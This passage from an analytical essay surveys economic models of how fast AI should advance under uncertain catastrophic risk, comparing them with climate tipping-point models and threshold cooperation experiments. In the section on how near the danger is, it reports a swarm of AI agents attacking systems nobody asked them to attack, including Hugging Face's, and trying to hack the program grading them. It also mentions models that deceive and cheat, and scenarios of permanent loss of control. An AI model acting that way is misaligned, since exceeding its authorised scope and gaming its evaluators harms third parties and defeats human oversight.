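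The rule therefore matters most for a catastrophe of moderate size that is expensive to prevent, especially when experts disagree widely about its odds. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation fits this description if it would cost a few per cent of output. In McInerney and Keller's model, the 1-in-10 limit requires the same protection whether the collapse costs 1% or 3%.

The choice of rule often matters less for cuts in the next few years. In McInerney and colleagues' runs, abatement with full confidence in the probabilities differs from abatement with no confidence in them by only about five percentage points in 2015, but by about forty in 2100. Most of Rennels and colleagues' 100 paths cut emissions rapidly until 2030 and diverge only after that. A government can therefore begin with similar cuts under several of these rules while people still disagree about which to use. A strict limit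 on the odds is the main exception, because meeting it may require deep cuts before anyone has learned much more.

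## Models of AI development under uncertain danger

Since 2023, several economists and a philosopher have used formal models to study how fast AI should advance while its dangers are still unknown. None of the models discussed here contains a capability threshold of unknown position, the direct counterpart of an unknown temperature threshold. Most use a hazard, and the others assume that AI is either good or bad and that nobody yet knows which. Their conclusions about early restraint differ mainly because of different assumptions about what people can do with the extra time.

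### Danger per month and danger per step

An AI system already in use can do harm for as long as people keep running it. Building a more capable system adds a separate danger, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls these dangers state hazard and step hazard, and credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Let F be AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ḟ the speed at which it rises. If nothing makes the technology safer along the way, the total hazard of going from 0 to 1 is

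$$H=\int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{\dot F}\,dF+\int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

where h is the state hazard per month and k the step hazard per unit of capability. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Halving the speed doubles the part that comes from state hazard, because developers spend twice as long at every level, and leaves the part that comes from step hazard unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that state hazard is 1% a month and that the steps add 0.2 in total to the cumulative hazard. Going from 0 to 1 then carries a 32% chance of catastrophe if it takes 18 months and a 43% chance if it takes 36. Slowing down raises the risk here, and it can help only if people use the added months to reduce the danger or if haste makes each step riskier.

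Step hazard on its own works much like a fixed unknown threshold. The two share a formula when the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in which case the step hazard at capability F is 1/(1 − F). Adding state hazard makes them differ, because staying at the same capability is then no longer safe.

### When speed is the safer choice

If all the danger is state hazard, there is a case for going faster. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) first models a world in which the yearly risk of human extinction, or something equally bad, depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress then means less time at every dangerous level. If technology eventually makes the world safe enough, acceleration raises the chance of long-run survival, even if it raises the danger for the next few years. If technology never does, catastrophe is certain at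 any speed. Stopping for good is the worst policy in this model because the yearly risk never goes away. For example, a world sent back to 1924 would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024).

They are open about how much this depends on everything speeding up together. In one of their examples, the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves with time alone:

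$$\delta_t=\frac{(1+t)^k}{(1+t)^2}$$

where k determines how fast technology grows. If k is 0.5, the chance of surviving forever is 14%. If k is 1 or more, it is zero. Freezing technology would give 37%, the best result of the three. A government that held back the most capable AI systems while work on security and AI safety continued would be closer to this example than to a slowdown of all technology.

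The case for speed gets stronger if policy responds to growth. Richer people have more to lose and are hurt less by a small cut in consumption, so a planner should spend more on safety as the economy grows. Under the best policy, the yearly risk can rise and then fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. This gives some reason to expect a safer future, but only if governments spend the money on safety.

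Faster progress can also make each step more dangerous. In slides for the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Each step carries the same danger at any speed if ζ is 1, but if ζ is above 1, running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. Suppose ζ is 2, state hazard is 1% a month, and the step hazard of a given advance is 0.12 if the advance takes a year. The total hazard is then 0.24. Taking either six months or two years would raise it to 0.30.

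The safest speed in such a model is therefore between zero and the maximum. *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper in which any state hazard keeps the safest growth rate above zero. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further and conclude that this rate may easily be high. But this rate is for technology in general, and it doesn't show whether AI is now advancing faster or slower than its safest pace.

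### Time to find out whether AI is harmful

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a planner who can learn by waiting. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster, such as ruinous disinformation or cyberattacks. They took the 10% median from a survey of AI experts about existential risk and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. A sector using the new technology at that moment has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.

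Quiet years are good news here. The probability μ that a disaster is coming falls according to

$$\dot\mu=-\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu)$$

where λ is the yearly rate at which a pending disaster arrives. In the example, 20% becomes 8% after twenty quiet years and 3% after forty. A sector should switch once

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from switching this year, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster arrives this year and traps the sector in the new technology. The bracket is the sector's permanent loss if that happens, which is the old technology's output plus the damage d from the new one in excess of what it produces. The growth rates are g, and ρ is the discount rate.

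Adoption should start slowly and speed up. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the last sectors switch after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, they switch after almost 60. Faster progress justifies more delay because the damage grows with the technology's capability. It also makes the distant future so valuable that waiting a few years matters little by comparison. The first uses still come earlier, at about year 9 instead of about year 18.

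The planner is very cautious in this example, since without the possibility of disaster every sector would switch as soon as the new technology pulled ahead. But the example favors waiting, because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. In the slower case it leads by only 6% after ten years, so the planner has given up very little. More importantly, the model assumes that society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman say that they chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and that early use might increase either learning or danger.

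Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. There are two periods, and harm can only come to light through use: if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Let b be the benefit of full adoption, d the damage if AI is harmful, and β the weight on the second period. If people can abandon AI once they see the harm, full adoption at the start is worth

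$$b-\mu d+\beta\,(1-\mu)\,b$$

The planner should adopt as long as this is positive, which means that μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoff.) With b at 1, d at 4 and β at 0.9, Gans's assumptions give these rates of adoption in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
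|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When AI adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt AI even at odds of harm that would rule it out if there were nothing to learn. When adoption is irreversible, the planner should be more cautious, but still less cautious than if there were nothing to learn. At a 27% chance of harm, the planner still adopts AI in almost half the economy to find out whether it is safe, despite an expected loss in the first period.

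Gans considers harms with some precedent, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the argument for speed works best for those. It doesn't apply to a catastrophe that prevents any further learning. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, learning from use has the same flaw as finding a climate threshold by crossing it.

Real developers learn both as time passes and as the technology grows in scale, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, the technology is either good, so that more of it is always better for society, or bad, so that more is always worse. Nobody can scale it back. A developer chooses the pace, may know more than the regulator, and puts less weight on the harm than society does or more weight on the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly what the developer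 wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on scale gives the regulator the best guarantee in the worst case. To find the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly:

$$\max_{\ell_1\le \ell_2\le\dots}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\beta^{\,t-1}\,v(\theta,\ell_t)$$

Here ℓ is the scale of the technology, θ is its unknown type, and v is the benefit to society. That path becomes an upper limit on how fast the developer can go, and the regulator adjusts it as new information arrives.

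The regulator can't guarantee itself more than this, because in the worst case the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. Letting the developer stay below the cap does no harm, because a developer less cautious than society will hold back only for a good reason, such as private evidence of danger or the hope of learning something soon. At a 20% chance of harm in the irreversible case above, the cap would be 69% in the first period, then rise to 100% if no harm had appeared and stay at 69% if it had. Without the cap, a developer who counted only half the damage would have gone straight to 100%.

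The theorem gives the form of the rule but not how strict it should be. The best cap may be loose from the start if people learn a great deal from using the technology and little from waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that their result still holds if people can, over time, make a bad technology good through safety research or new laws, and if this gets harder as the technology spreads.

### Time for safety research

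Gan's model is the most detailed account of that last possibility. A developer divides its compute, meaning its chips and the power to run them, between customers, research on more capable systems and safety research. Three equations describe the result:

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}\qquad \dot S=a\,\sigma\,y(s)\qquad \lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Capability F rises with the compute used for capability research, a share x of the total K. The function φ grows with F because better AI speeds up AI research. Safety knowledge S grows with s, the share of compute used for safety research, but with diminishing returns, so multiplying the usual share by twenty makes S grow only 2.7 times as fast. The last equation gives λ, the monthly hazard of a catastrophe, defined here as losing control of AI for good. Safety knowledge reduces the state hazard and the step hazard in the same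 proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves both.

In this model, the regulator doesn't know a, the productivity of safety research. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling, and that no advance will come more than a year late, since a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. Both promises have to hold for every value of a that the regulator can't rule out. This resembles the max-min rule for climate policy, except that the regulator guards against unproductive research rather than a low threshold.

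Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. In Gan's version of this scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17 months. The two promises allow at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central value, no policy can keep both promises.

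One policy that can keep them is to learn first. The developer puts all its compute into safety for twelve months, then follows the original 18-month path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research that once needed half of it now needs an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The policy works if research productivity is at least 69% of its central value. At exactly that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with research productivity at its central value. Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

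If the regulator could rule out anything below the central value, the developer would learn for seven and a half months and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services, again with an 8% risk. Better evidence about safety research would therefore allow the same protection with a much smaller loss of services.

Early months are worth more than late ones in this scenario. If a developer pauses for a short time and then continues along the same path, each month of the pause saves

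$$m A-w$$

of total hazard, where m is the safety knowledge gained, A is all the hazard still ahead and w is the state hazard of the current system. At the start, a month of safety research at its usual share removes about 8% of a future hazard of 1.39 and adds only 0.002 in the meantime. From month 16 onwards, the same pause does more harm than good. By then the current system is dangerous and little hazard is left for research to reduce.

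All the judgements about risk behind these figures come from one group, and one of them nearly decides the result. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research by finding the value that would make a year's pause cut the risk from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for strict regulation. The model therefore assumes from the start that a year of safety research is effective. Gan says that nobody has measured this productivity and that the numbers are not estimates.

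If research accomplishes nothing, most ways of slowing down raise the risk. Holding capability research to a small share of compute raises it from 75% to about 80%, and making researchers use AI models that are 21 months old raises it to about 92%. A year's pause at the very start still lowers the risk to about 70%, because the developer waits with a fairly harmless system while compute grows and then passes quickly through the dangerous levels. That advantage could disappear if moving faster makes each step riskier, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case with ζ above 1.

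The benefit of learning first also depends on the size of the danger. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk is 10% and research works just as well, learning first cuts the risk to under 1%, a reduction of about nine percentage points instead of 67, at the same cost to customers. Gan doesn't convert risk into money, so the model shows what a given level of safety costs but not how much safety is worth buying. It also treats the rival as a fixed deadline, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that competition itself affects the balance between speed and safety.

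### How much danger the gains justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does put a price on the danger. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction, δ. The planner chooses how many years' worth of AI growth to accept, and should accept more as long as

$$\delta\,v(c)<g$$

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today v is about 6, and it rises as people get richer.

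With a yearly risk of 1%, how long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should not start in either case, because 2% times 6 is 12%, which is more than the growth rate the AI provides. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

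Jones doesn't consider a planner who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 2%, but the best choice in that case follows from the model. With logarithmic well-being and equal odds, it is about seven and a half years of AI growth. Averaging the best choices for the two risks gives 20 years, so that shortcut is misleading here too and errs towards too little caution. However, seven and a half years is barely better than not using AI at all, so the calculation is a poor basis for confidence either way.

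In a second version, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the moment people start using AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

For a planner with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from consumption. Longer lives offset the danger more directly, since both affect how long people live. Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no health benefits, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because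 many more generations get to live longer.

These cut-offs alone do not settle whether early restraint is justified, because the danger in Jones's models never falls. Waiting therefore achieves nothing, and the only choice is whether to accept the risk. Jones points out that if safety work can lower the risk, it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and then apply the cut-offs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that even an unlikely AI catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety research.

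### Fast at first, with a pause near the end

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case against waiting long. The paper counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might expect to live 1,400 more years. Launching it now rather than never would therefore lengthen their average remaining life as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

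That is a comparison with never, and the more useful question is when. Each year of delay lets safety work reduce the risk, but about one person in forty dies waiting. If the risk P falls at a constant rate r, the average life is longest when the launch comes once P has fallen to

$$P^{*}=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1 in 1,400. Starting from a 50% risk, this gives:

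| Yearly rate at which the risk falls | Launch when the risk reaches | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Launch at once | 0 |
| 5% | 32% | 9 |
| 10% | 19% | 9 |
| 20% | 11% | 8 |
| 50% | 5% | 5 |

The best delay before launch is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the delay, and when it is fast, a short delay is enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with delays that rarely reach ten years unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. Discounting later years of life at 3% lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less. A better quality of life after launch shortens it.

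Bostrom then lets the pace of safety work vary over time. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they should learn very quickly for some weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more and more slowly. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the dangerous capability quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before using it widely. In many scenarios, developers should speed up the early stage to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. Safety tests improve the plan by letting developers launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures.

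A planner who also counted future generations could reach a very different answer, because those generations would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay of a few decades. Bostrom sets them aside here, but notes that earlier work, including his own from 2003, shows that counting them can in theory justify even very long delays.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. People may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Work may move to less careful developers or into military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may be explosive once it ends. The calculation leaves out all of these risks, so a real pause may not work as well as a modelled one.

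Much of the apparent disagreement between Gan and Bostrom about whether to pause early or late comes from their assumptions, including whether safety research on today's systems will still be useful for later ones. In Gan's scenario, this research keeps its full value, and a year's pause works best at the start. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best starting point moves to month 9 of 18. Even then, the later pause is only slightly better, leaving a risk of 27% instead of 30%.

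The other assumption concerns danger during the pause. In Bostrom's main model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so the only harm from holding back a finished system is the ordinary deaths during those months. Bostrom also tests doubling the death rate once the system exists, which modestly shortens the best pause. In Gan's model, the most capable system is already in use and dangerous, and by the last two months a pause adds more risk than it removes. A plan to hurry now and pause later therefore depends on developers being able to study a dangerous system for months without losing control of it.

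## The case for a comparable increase in AI precaution

In most climate models, a tipping point in an unknown place raises the optimal carbon tax by somewhere between a third and several-fold. An argument for similar caution with AI needs six premises:

1. At some level of capability, AI becomes likely to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows where that level is.
2. It may lie within the next few steps of progress.
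3. Crossing it can't be undone, and the loss would be large compared with the gains from AI.
4. Slowing down makes a crossing less likely and doesn't merely postpone it.
5. Developers learn something useful during the delay.
6. Rivals don't cancel out the restraint.

If all six hold, developers should slow down now by more than the harms of today's systems would justify.

### What a delay has to buy

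Suppose a government is deciding whether to hold back the next step in AI by d months. The delay is worthwhile if

$$q\,r\,L > d\,g$$

Here q is the chance that the next step causes a catastrophe, r is the share of that chance that the delay removes, L is the loss, and g is the gain given up per month of delay.

The following numbers are invented. A catastrophe costs 100 years of world output, each month of delay costs 1% of a year's output, and a three-month delay removes 10% of the risk of catastrophe. The delay then costs 0.03 years of output, or about eleven days. If the next step has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the delay saves 0.1 years of output on average, which is more than it costs. If the chance is 0.1%, the delay saves only 0.01 years, which is less than it costs. The delay breaks even when the chance is 0.3%.

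If the delay removes none of the danger, r is zero and it never pays, however large the loss. (Postponing a catastrophe by three months does give people three more months of output. But that alone would cover the cost only if the chance of catastrophe were above 12%.)

The same numbers give a best length for the delay, if every further three months removes another tenth of the danger that remains.

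| Chance that the next step causes a catastrophe | Expected saving from a three-month delay | Best length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 years of output | None |
| 0.3% | 0.03 years of output | 1 to 2 months |
| 1% | 0.1 years of output | 3 years |
| 10% | 1 year of output | Over 8 years |

The calculation shows which disagreements matter, but a government can't use it to determine how long to wait, because informed people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary at least as widely as those in the rows of this table.

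### A dangerous level that nobody has located

Some developers already base their safety rules on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they judge that serious harm becomes possible and stronger safeguards are needed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, though it had not established that it did. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

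Both companies acted before they knew whether they had crossed a threshold, as they should according to the argument. But they did so by adding safeguards, which costs much less than holding back a model.

A developer's threshold, like the 2 °C target in climate policy, is a line that people have drawn, and crossing it doesn't necessarily trigger anything. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) notes that no scientific consensus identifies 2 °C as the dangerous level. AI thresholds are also vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed regulatory system for leaving its threshold definitions and measurement methods far less developed than its other parts.

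There may be no sharp threshold. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum. It runs from models writing code for filtering data to a model that would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Bostrom also accepts that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances rather than a single launch, but expects the same trade-offs to apply.

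The argument still holds if the danger from AI is gradual, because nearly all the large climate estimates come from models in which the hazard rises steadily with temperature. A developer who stops is safe if the danger lies only in crossing a fixed level, but if it grows with capability and persists, caution also requires attention to the systems already in use.

The dangerous level may also change over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a disaster that is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. The further ahead the AI is, the greater the hazard. This may be a better picture of AI than a fixed cliff edge, and it makes time valuable in a way that a pure threshold model does not, because the safety threshold rises as time passes.

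### How near the danger might be

Climate modellers can measure steps towards a threshold in degrees. AI has no agreed scale, so the chance that the next step is the dangerous one depends on how many steps people divide the future into. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous level exists and, if it does, each of the next 50 generations of models is equally likely to be the first to reach it. The next generation then carries a 1% risk. Spreading the same 50% evenly over five generations raises that risk to 10%, and spreading it over 500 lowers it to 0.1%.

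In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei cites two recent developments as reasons to think the danger is close. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

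The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a task in ways their developers don't want. It is weaker evidence of how much more capable agents would have to be to cause a catastrophe, and Amodei's dates are one person's judgement. Some critics suspect that regulation would mainly protect the leading companies, which is a reason to scrutinize those companies' proposals but not evidence that the danger is far away.

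The risk from the next generation of AI models can rise even as safe releases make it less likely that a dangerous level exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a level exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten generations. The first generation carries a 5% risk. After five safe generations, the chance that a dangerous level exists has fallen to 33%, but the risk from the next generation has risen to 6.7%. Developers have released many stronger models without a catastrophe since people called for a pause in 2023, but this record is less reassuring than a sceptic might think.

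### How much there is to lose

The argument works only if the potential loss is very large. Amodei estimates that a swarm in control of the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is less than 1% of a year's world output. Even if the next step were certain to cause that damage, a three-month delay that removed a tenth of the danger would save at most 0.001 years of output and would cost 0.03 years. Harm on this scale may justify better security or holding back a particular system, but only something like a permanent loss of control over AI can justify slowing the whole field.

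Bostrom objects to long delays because the gains from AI could also be very large. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by three months would result in around 15 million more deaths. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

This comparison can be put into the inequality using Bostrom's figures, in which a person alive today has about a 0.2% chance of dying in any given month. If the loss from a catastrophe is still 100 years of output, and that represents everything people could gain, a month of delay means losing 0.2 years of output, twenty times the earlier figure. The break-even chance of catastrophe for a three-month delay then rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

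That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed medical benefits. If AI added 20 years to the average remaining life instead of more than a thousand, the highest risk of death worth accepting to build it, rather than never building it, would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom's calculation also excludes future generations.

### Arriving later at the same level

The argument's greatest difficulty is that delaying AI doesn't reduce risk in the way that cutting emissions does. Emissions cuts can lower the peak temperature, as they did in Lemoine and Traeger's runs, which makes crossing a threshold less likely. An AI model that arrives three months late is just as capable as it would have been on time, so if the dangerous level of capability is fixed and nothing else changes, the delay removes none of the risk.

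The closest AI counterpart to a lower temperature peak would be a permanent limit on capability, which few advocates of slowing AI propose. A temporary delay has to work differently. It may make each step safer by leaving more time for testing, or give a government the chance to stop development if the evidence looks bad.

Most importantly, safety research may raise the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Climate policy has no equivalent, since nothing oceanographers learn will raise the level of warming at which the Atlantic circulation collapses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a rising safety threshold, a pause lets safety catch up. If AI is six months of full-speed progress ahead of safety, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI, a twelve-month pause closes the gap. Firms can then proceed at the speed of safety without any risk.

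Efforts to slow AI may produce less delay than they appear to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same account of AI progress as the earlier model of risk ceilings. In its model, halving the share of computing power used to make AI more capable delays the final system only from 18 months to 22, because total computing power keeps growing. As in the earlier model, a delay can even increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing.

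Slowing AI development can have enormous benefits when safety research is productive. In Gan's main scenario, slowing down by one month from full speed reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If a catastrophe costs 100 years of output, that month of delay is worth about two years of output, far more than almost any plausible cost of delay. This result depends on Gan's assumptions that the risk is very high and that safety research is effective.

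### What the extra months would teach

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. On this view, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

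Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, is much less optimistic. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help, and expects making the risk very small to take many years. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

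Slow research raises the chance of catastrophe needed to justify any delay, but it can also lengthen the best delay once that chance is high enough. If three months of research removes only 1% of the danger instead of 10%, the break-even chance of catastrophe rises from 0.3% to 3%. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, the best delay in the invented example rises from just over eight years to about 30. A government that thinks research is slow therefore has reason to reject a short pause, either because it thinks the danger is too small to justify any delay or because it thinks the danger is great enough to justify a much longer one.

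Developers also learn some things only by running AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents behaves, which tests of a single model might have missed. If the development of new models slows, researchers can still gather this kind of evidence from existing ones, but they can't observe abilities that no model has yet.

### Uncertain thresholds and cooperation

Even when a delay would benefit everyone, each developer or country may prefer to let the others delay. Experiments about climate change have shown that an uncertain threshold makes this temptation stronger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each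 player lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made pledges, neither of which was binding.

| What the players knew | Average number of chips bought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | All 10 groups avoided it |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 77 | No group avoided it |
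| Both uncertain | 80 | No group avoided it |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed a higher target, 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than half that many, and 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested narrower ranges, all centred on 150 chips. Four of ten groups bought enough to be completely safe when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but no group avoided the loss when it lay between 140 and 160.

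The reason for this sudden change is a comparison that each player makes. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Suppose the other players are doing their share to make the group completely safe. If the range is 10 chips wide, leaving out one chip adds a 10% chance of losing €15, which is an expected loss of €1.50, so it is better to buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, so it is better to keep the money. The dividing line is

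$$\frac{\text{loss to each player}}{\text{net cost of a chip}}=\frac{15}{0.95}\approx 15.8\ \text{chips}$$

A single planner facing wide uncertainty can give up on precaution for a similar reason: each unit of restraint adds too little safety. In the experiment, the group as a whole would still have gained from full cooperation, but individual players would not have gained by cooperating.

The dividing line depends on how much each player stands to lose. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would move to 158 chips, and cooperation could be stable even if the threshold could fall anywhere between 100 and 200. A developer who believed an AI catastrophe would kill everyone might be in this position, while one who worried only about future profits might not. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on voluntary pledges to prevent moderate harms, but weaker evidence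 of how people would behave if they believed their own lives were at stake.

Better information can help if it is precise enough. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round game in which groups of six had to pay an unknown amount, between $0 and $240, to prevent a loss. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range. A warning that put the threshold within 10% of $120 increased cooperation, though not reliably, while one that put it within 30% did not. AI tests cannot yet estimate where a catastrophe would begin with anything close to either level of precision. But Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none, so warning of a threshold may still help.

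### Races between developers

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. Only development is dangerous, and the risk depends only on the more advanced firm's level, so disaster in effect strikes when that firm crosses an unknown threshold.

Competition can lead firms to accept more risk than they would if they coordinated. Suppose, for illustration, that another month of progress raises a firm's own profits by 3% and lowers its rival's by 2%. If both firms advance, each gains only 1%, so they would do best to agree to stop when the risk of disaster reaches 1% a month. But a firm deciding alone weighs the risk against its own 3% gain. In the model, both firms therefore continue until the risk reaches 3% a month, even if each can see at once when the other stops.

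Competition therefore makes firms go too far, but it doesn't force them to continue forever. A firm that stops at 3% knows its rival will see this and no longer have a reason to go on. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined in, and Amodei agreed. They would then need to coordinate, which depends on whether they can observe and trust each other.

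If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. They are certain to do so if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop, even when both are willing to stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can make things worse at first, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Both race when the danger is low, and both develop AI no faster than safety research allows when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide a new model until its release, because one firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

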